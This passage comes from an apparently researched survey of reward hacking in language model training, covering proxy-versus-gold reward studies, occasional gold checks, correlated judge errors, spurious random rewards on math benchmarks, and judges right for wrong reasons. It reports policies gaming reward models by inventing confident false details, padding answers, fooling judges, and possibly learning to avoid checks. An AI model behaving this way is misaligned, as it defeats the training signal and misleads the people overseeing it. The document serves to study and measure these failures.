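$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances were equal, half of the gain would be real, and the gold reward would keep rising. The team mainly blames answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even once the extra text is padding.

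Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, although the team warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

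Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data more precisely in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the reward as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fits almost equally well, and under either formula the returns from extra data diminish quickly. They selected and reweighted existing answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the law holds when training changes the policy.

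### Splitting the preference data

A developer with real users has no gold model that is right by definition. Bai and colleagues instead split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policies had begun to exploit it. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

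This test needs no new labels, but it only detects errors that differ between the halves. The same crowdworkers supplied both halves, and the team noticed that these workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Reward models trained on either half could learn this preference, and a policy that invented links would then score well with both. The team warns of such "correlated robustness failures" and doesn't regard the test as conclusive.

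### How much of the gain was real

*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), brings the gold model method up to date. The title borrows a term from economics for income that someone gains without producing anything of value. Here, "rent" is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, with both on a common scale. The paper's capture index is the share of the proxy's gain that the gold model doesn't confirm:

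$$\text{CI}=1-\frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}}$$

If training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 1 means that the gold reward did not rise at all, and anything higher means that the answers got worse.

The team trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies built on Qwen and Llama, in all four combinations. The gold reward was the average of two public reward models with 8 billion parameters. Each proxy correctly predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences. After training, the team asked each policy 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws and novels.

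| Policy | Proxy in training | Capture index | Facts correct | Facts unanswered | Details invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (start) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (start) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, true or not, and policies trained against it invented such details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, so policies trained against it mostly explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it. A developer could not have predicted which behavior to expect from either the proxies' accuracy or the capture index. For the Qwen policy, the index was nearly the same with both proxies.

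An ordinary factual quiz would have caught one of these habits far more easily than the other. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy fell from 35% to 2% correct. The Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy lost only 6 points, and the quiz had no questions about things that don't exist.

Sycophancy didn't grow in any of the four combinations. When a policy accepted a user's wrong suggestion, the gold reward was much lower, but the proxy reward was about the same as for other answers. The proxies neither penalized nor favored agreement, so training with them didn't encourage it. The team suspects that a reward model that favors agreement would increase sycophancy.

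The gold reward leveled off in these experiments instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. A rise followed by a fall is therefore only one possible pattern. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a simple case with no fall, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

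### Occasional gold checks

The team next tested whether a few gold checks during training could reduce the exploitation. Each answer had a probability $p$ of being checked. Unchecked answers earned the proxy reward as usual, and checked ones earned

$$z_{\text{gold}}-F\cdot\max(0,\rho-\tau)$$

Here $\rho$ is the answer's rent, $F$ is the size of the fine, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting models' answers stayed under. The random checks in the table all have the same expected fine, $pF=1$. The targeted checks applied whenever the training proxy scored an answer much higher than a proxy from the other family did. Because the gold reward was now part of training, the team used two Gemma 4 judges, from a different model family, to measure how often a trained policy beat the starting model.

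| Checks | Answers checked | Fine $F$ | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild fines worked better than rare severe ones. With the rare fines, checking 2% of answers halved the capture index but raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. The outside judges were necessary because anyone looking only at the index would have thought the problem was half solved.

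Targeted checks had the highest win rate of the partial methods, but their lead over random checks at 5% was within the margin of error, and they used more checks than planned. A small excess of answers also fell just below the threshold that triggered a check, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid checks. However, the difference from random checking was not statistically clear.

Two common remedies did worse than no checks. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and rewarding the lower of two proxy scores lowered it to 61.4%. More training data for the proxy helped a lot. With best-of-64 sampling, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Using a reward model from a different family than the policy made little difference to how much the policy could exploit it.

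Gold checks are easy to run when the gold model is a program on the same server, but each run produced about 307,000 answers, so having people check 5% of them would take about 15,000 ratings. The experiments also used policies with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the best checking rate could differ for larger ones.

### When the gold model is also wrong

As the number of available answers grew, the proxy in the riddle experiment eventually selected a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it counted as an improvement by the experiment's own standard.

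Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. It measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't detect errors that both make.

Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using several evaluators. Their two gold models agreed on 91% of a set of answer pairs, and the Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 86%. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated judges gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

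$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\times 0.21}$$

For ten judges this is about 3.5, the figure the paper reports. Even with an unlimited number of judges it would stay below five.

A stronger reference evaluator makes fewer mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to share the ones it does make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

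Groups of reward models, like panels of judges, keep the errors their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained groups of reward models on human preferences and found that they reduced reward hacking but that several exploits survived. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement within a group can't reveal shared errors either. The three-judge panel in later work on medical and science answers has the same limit, and at least one policy has fooled both the judge that trained it and its reference judge.

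A gold score that falls while the proxy reward rises is therefore stronger evidence than one that holds steady. The fall shows that the two evaluators score the effects of training differently, whereas a steady score may only mean that both reward the same exploit. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known correct verdicts to find shared mistakes. The questions about made-up laws and novels work similarly. The researchers had invented the names, so they knew that any confident details were false, however highly a gold model scored them.

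## Math scores that rose under random rewards

When a program checks the answers, a higher math score usually means more correct answers, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Developers tend to credit the reward they trained with. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Spurious Rewards* by training models with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were correct.

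### Five rewards

The team used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training in math, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Each run used a different rule for which answers earned a point.

| Reward | An answer earns a point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
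| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | It puts anything at all in the box for the final answer | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On AIME 2024, a harder set of problems from a US high school contest, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3.

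Unlike a random reward, the incorrect reward may still carry some information about good reasoning. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was often largely sound. A few may have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a similar dataset in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

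By contrast, the random, incorrect and format rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or OLMo, the openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even within the Qwen family, the random reward did not clearly help the general-purpose models, though the other rewards did.

### Habits from pretraining

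Shao and colleagues argue that scores rose because training amplified habits the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem and then predicted its output, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Under the random reward, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%.

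If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, the switch to code would have raised the overall score to

$$0.956\times 60.9+0.044\times 28.0\approx 59.5$$

This is about 10 points above the starting score, a little under half of the gain. The rest must come from better answers within each style, or from the model switching to code on the questions where code helped most. Questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement, averaged over the rewards.

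The team also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo already wrote code in 98% of its answers. Amplifying that habit would not help such a model, because it got only 21% of its answers with code right, compared with 40% of those without.

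Code is only part of the explanation, though. When only answers without Python could earn points, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding the model just for avoiding repetition also raised its score. Several of this model's habits seem to correlate with correct answers, and training can strengthen any of them.

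### A low starting score

Some of the improvement didn't require training. Shao and colleagues tried different prompts on the untrained model. When the prompt was a paragraph of lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as placeholder text, the model scored 68.8%, only 2 points below its score after training with random rewards. Not every meaningless prompt helped, so the result mostly shows how poorly the default prompt brought out what the model could do.

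*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse with the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from recovering the score the model could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reasonably argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training.

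### The dispute over clipping

A low starting score leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why coin flips would move the model in the right direction. GRPO converts the reward $r_i$ of each answer into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. When rewards are random, the average advantage of every answer is zero. Random rewards therefore don't help just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, since most of the penalized answers are right too.

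Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, the cap on step size that GRPO takes over from PPO. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The policy maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,0.8,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. With coin flips the average push is therefore downward. Below 0.8 the average push is upward, and between the two limits the pushes cancel out.

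Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so a small rise can trigger the downward push. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, but the token can still get the upward push if it falls below 0.68. On average, clipping therefore favors what the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code.

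In the team's experiments, runs with clipping improved consistently. Runs without it showed no meaningful gain on average, though some improved a lot. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which makes them weaker tests. Shao and colleagues nonetheless present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper, though the first version left the exact mechanism open.

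Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The conflicting training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping theory than this calculation, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping can add up.

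Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to models that are already strong. If $n$ of the $G$ answers to a prompt are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, which could explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training. But the formula gives the same loss for 4 correct answers as for 12. The loss also always equals the whole signal that a correct reward would have provided, so on average no useful signal is left, and the formula can't explain why accuracy rises. The paper adds that in strong models a smaller share of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This makes improvement more plausible but doesn't explain its size.

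### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems, and often their solutions, which is called *benchmark contamination*. To test for it, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
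| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about perfect powers of 2, and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem, but it could not complete any problem from the two newest sets.

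The gains from random rewards also depended on the age of the problems. The organizers of AIME 2025 wrote its problems after the release of all the models in the study. On this test, Shao and colleagues found that the rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so a difference of less than about 2 points may be due to chance.

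Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most slight gains, which shrank on the longer problems. The team concludes that contamination, rather than strong math ability, explains the earlier results. This conclusion is a little too strong, because long calculations with decimals differ greatly from MATH-500 problems and may not benefit from the same habits. The correct reward also gave partial credit based on how close an answer was, which the random reward could not do.

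*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds support from the models' internals, where it found signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which looks more like learning the answer format than learning math.

Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems, fits the contamination theory less well. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that it was one of the two benchmarks whose scores changed most under such rewards. Yet in the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished only 0.4% of the Minerva problems word for word. This doesn't refute contamination, since a model may remember a solution without being able to recite the question, but it does show that the completion test doesn't predict every gain.

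Chen and colleagues also tested a distilled Llama model, which had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% under random rewards before training became unstable, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But they note that the models used to create the Llama model were contaminated too, so the result can't show that the effect occurs without contamination.

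### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers used computer-generated arithmetic word problems, which a model can't have memorized, and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. In a version from late in pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. In a version from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%.

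The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Someone who tested a single version could easily conclude that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards.

To test whether the model itself mattered, the team trained the late-pretraining and mid-training versions on the same stored answers and coin flips, 16 times for each combination.

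| Source of the answers | Version in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | Late pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Late pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Late pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version was more responsive even when both versions learned from the same material. The second row is weak evidence for this, because one of its 16 runs gained 66.5 points, which raised the average by about 4.2 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier version did. The last two rows are more convincing, because no single run could account for the difference between them.

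In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The paper also proves that random rewards give the policy no information about which answers are correct, provided that nobody uses the correct answers to choose when to stop or which run to keep. Choosing the best of 32 runs by test score does use the correct answers, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

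Gupta and Joshi say the dispute over the mechanism is unresolved. Memorized problems probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't explain OLMo's gains on generated problems. Clipping may contribute in some setups, though two teams disagree about whether it helps. The explanations are partly compatible. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that clipping strengthens memorized answers because the model already assigns them high probability.

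### How much a gain reveals about the reward

Under any of these explanations, a math score can rise a lot although the reward contains no information about math. Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the usual inference. Observing a gain multiplies the odds that the reward was informative by

$$\frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{informative reward})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{uninformative reward})}$$

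Suppose an informative reward raises a model's math score 95% of the time. A higher score then multiplies the odds that the reward is informative by only about 1.2 if an uninformative reward also raises the score 80% of the time, but by 19 if it does so 5% of the time. These percentages are invented, but the 80% case resembles Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and the 5% case resembles the Llama and OLMo models in the same study.

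None of the five rewards came from a model of human preferences, so *Spurious Rewards* doesn't show a hacked reward model. A policy can't exploit a random reward, because every answer is equally likely to be rewarded. But the study undermines a common defense of reward models, which is that training on them raised task scores. A reward model that mostly favored long or flattering answers might provide little information about whether a math answer was right, and a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still improve at math while training on its scores. Shao and colleagues did not test this case, but their results make it plausible.

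The most direct control is to repeat the training with random rewards and compare the gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 7.7 points more than random ones did. This difference is better evidence of what the reward contributed than the full 29.1-point gain, though it may understate the contribution if both runs approach the same maximum score. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, so the control roughly doubles the computing time for a single experiment. One random run is not enough, given how much Mao and colleagues' runs varied.

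A control with random rewards can also provide evidence in favor of a reward, as in a case that Gupta and Joshi describe. Lv and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and its MATH-500 score still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed half of the rewards, which leaves no information on average, the model didn't learn. The gain at 40% therefore depended on the information that remained in the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that real checkers make consistent errors rather than random ones, so the result may not carry over to them.

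Testing on fresh problems, written or generated after the model's pretraining, rules out memorized answers. Scores can still rise because training amplified the model's existing habits, as the OLMo results show, so fresh problems can't replace the random-reward run. They also don't measure effects outside math, such as whether training made the policy less honest.

Testing several model families helps researchers avoid mistaking a peculiarity of one family for a general result. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen but often did not improve other families.

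## Two judges with equal benchmark scores and opposite training results

Even rewards assigned by coin flip can raise a math score, so a rise is weak evidence that a reward works. A drop can be better evidence that the reward has gone wrong. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same chatbot with two judges that had nearly identical scores on reward model benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the chatbot improved on outside tests in one run and got worse in the other.

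Both judges are generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose Alibaba model, and RRM-32B is a larger specialist judge. The table shows how often they gave the right verdict on three benchmarks, and how often a right verdict came with an unsound reason.

| Benchmark | Right verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
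|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The policy was Qwen3-8B. For each training prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy earned 1 point if the judge preferred its answer and lost 1 point otherwise. To limit padding, the policy also lost a point if its answer was too much longer than the fixed one. The limit ranged from 60% longer for short answers to 40% longer for long ones.

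With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on tests of chat, math and science, coding, and instruction-following kept rising. With RRM-32B as the judge, that average collapsed even though the reward kept rising. Neither the reward curve nor the judges' benchmark accuracy predicted the collapse.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and a short list of tips, and the other is a lecture about the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the first, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained with this judge can learn to write bullet points instead of learning to be kind.

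To measure such cases, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers and check whether the judge had named the same decisive point. The "unsound reasons" in the table are right verdicts that failed this check. A stricter score, which counts a right verdict only if its reason also passes, correlated with the trained policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

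These correlations cover only seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. So most of the evidence that accuracy fails to predict training results comes from one judge.

The size of the collapse is also uncertain, because the paper's results table leaves out the policy trained with RRM-32B. An average score of about 54.8 for that policy would reproduce five of the six published correlations. The policy started at 53.9, and the one trained with Qwen3-14B reached 59.1. If 54.8 was the final score, a developer who compared only the start and end of training would have seen a small gain, and only repeated tests during training would have revealed the decline. The figure could also come from earlier in the run, before the worst of the collapse.

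The measure of unsound reasons is also open to doubt. Gemini wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them, including itself, and it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of all the models tested. The team acknowledges that some verdicts have more than one good justification. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the verdict. Gemini's checks agreed well with human ones, but the team compared them on only 53 examples.

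A second experiment provides better evidence because the team changed the judges' reasoning and observed the effect. The team trained new judges in two ways, rewarding some for the right verdict alone and others for the right verdict with a matching reason. Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding both raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share of unsound reasons to 29.2%.

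Each judge then trained a copy of the Qwen3-8B policy. The next table shows average results for five tests with checkable answers (two sets of AIME math problems, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and IFBench) and, separately, for three chat tests (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge).

| Judge in training | Checkable tests | Chat tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
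| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

All six judges lowered the average on checkable tests, and the whole overall gain came from chat. The worst case was the 8B judge trained on verdicts alone. The policy trained with it fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on AIME 2025, while the policy's chat scores rose sharply. Judges trained on reasons did less damage than those trained on verdicts alone. The untrained Qwen3-8B was the best judge on the checkable tests, but it had the smallest effect on chat. A developer who chose a judge by math and coding scores would mostly be choosing the one that changed the policy least.

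The RRM-32B run is still the strongest evidence that downstream scores can expose a bad reward model. But the published curve combines checkable tests with chat tests, so it doesn't show whether math or coding scores alone would have revealed the problem.

### A coding score that fell as helpfulness rose

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* plots the reward from the helpfulness reward model against the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site with problems whose solutions can be checked objectively. As training continued, the reward rose and performance on Codeforces fell, which the DeepSeek team calls reward hacking.

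The decline in coding is hard to dispute, since a judge's taste doesn't affect whether a program works. Its cause is less clear, because training on everyday requests could make a policy worse at coding even with a perfect reward model. That would be an alignment tax rather than an exploit. The appendix doesn't describe the answers the reward model overrated or report whether people liked them less.

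The coding test still gave a useful warning, since it led the team to limit this kind of training to 400 steps. With that limit, and with program-checked rewards also in use, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 during the last stage. That result can't show whether 400 steps were also few enough to protect the quality of the model's advice. The team considers reward models for tasks like writing to be an unsolved problem.

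### What reward model benchmarks predict

Most reward model benchmarks measure pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer a higher score. Guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it presents one good answer with three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, but not flattery.

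Developers use these benchmarks to avoid the expense of full training runs, but there was already evidence against this practice in 2024. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training, as measured by people's votes. They also had reward models choose among up to 32 answers from the same language model. On a set of Python problems, many chose worse answers as the number of options grew, a form of over-optimization that accuracy on single pairs can't show.

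Malik and colleagues found that the value of their benchmark depends on how developers use the reward model. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with downstream results. They then trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. The team concludes that high accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

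This is reasonable, but the study would miss many cases of reward hacking. Six of the seven tasks in the best-of-16 test have checkable answers, so the high correlation mostly shows that the benchmark predicts scores on math, coding and similar tasks. For PPO, the team reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept its gains.

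The finding about base models suggests another possible explanation for the RRM-32B collapse, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy it was used to train. But Wang and colleagues found that a shared family made little difference to how much a policy could exploit its reward model, so it is unclear whether this explains the collapse.

A benchmark can predict training results better if it tests the quality the developer cares about. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark covering ten cultures that tests whether reward models recognize answers that fit a culture's common knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same language model as Malik and colleagues. Scores on the cultural benchmark explained more than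 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tests, while scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10%.

Some of this agreement may arise because GPT-4o both helped write the benchmark's questions and graded two of the three cultural tests, but the contrast with the translated benchmark is still large. By the same logic, a developer worried about flattery should test whether the reward model prefers flattering answers, because a general accuracy score is a poor substitute. General agreement scores also hid the weakness of judges that trained a chatbot to refuse requests.

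### Why some ranking errors do no harm

Accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of an error depends on what the policy already tends to write. In a simplified model with one prompt and unrelated answers, training changes the logit of an answer $y$, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

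$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If a reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below $V$, training makes both less likely, so the error does no harm unless one of them was the best answer available. Errors also matter little on answers the policy almost never writes, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero.

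An error can even help training. Suppose an excellent answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a poor one −1. These rewards come from the paper's demonstration, but the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Answer | Probability | Push with correct rewards | Push if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | +0.011 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.440 | −0.010 |
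| Poor | 0.49 | −0.451 | −0.010 |

With correct rewards, training reinforces the mediocre answer 40 times as strongly as the excellent one, only because the policy writes it more often. The policy soon settles on the mediocre answer and then improves very slowly. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as poor, training reinforces only the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough.

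They used this idea to develop a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using another reward model as the reference evaluator. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accounting for harmless errors is therefore not enough to make accuracy a reliable predictor.

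### Accuracy on the answers that training finds

Accuracy benchmarks are also weak because they use answers from existing models, while training keeps producing new answers that the reward model rates highly. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how different the two can be in a robotics experiment, *Goodhart in the Planner*. They trained a reward model on 500 comparisons of recorded movements by a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

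At each step, a planner generated 256 plans, all close to what a simple imitation policy would do. The reward model scored them, and the robot carried out the first action of their average, weighted toward the high-scoring plans. A harder search puts more of the weight on the top-scoring plans.

The reward model was right on 88% of comparisons held out from training, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true results of the plans it had to choose between. The imitation policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs without the reward model, but the drawer opened in only 11 of 20 runs with hard search.

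For one version of the planner, the paper derives how much a gentle search gains:

$$\text{true gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,s$$

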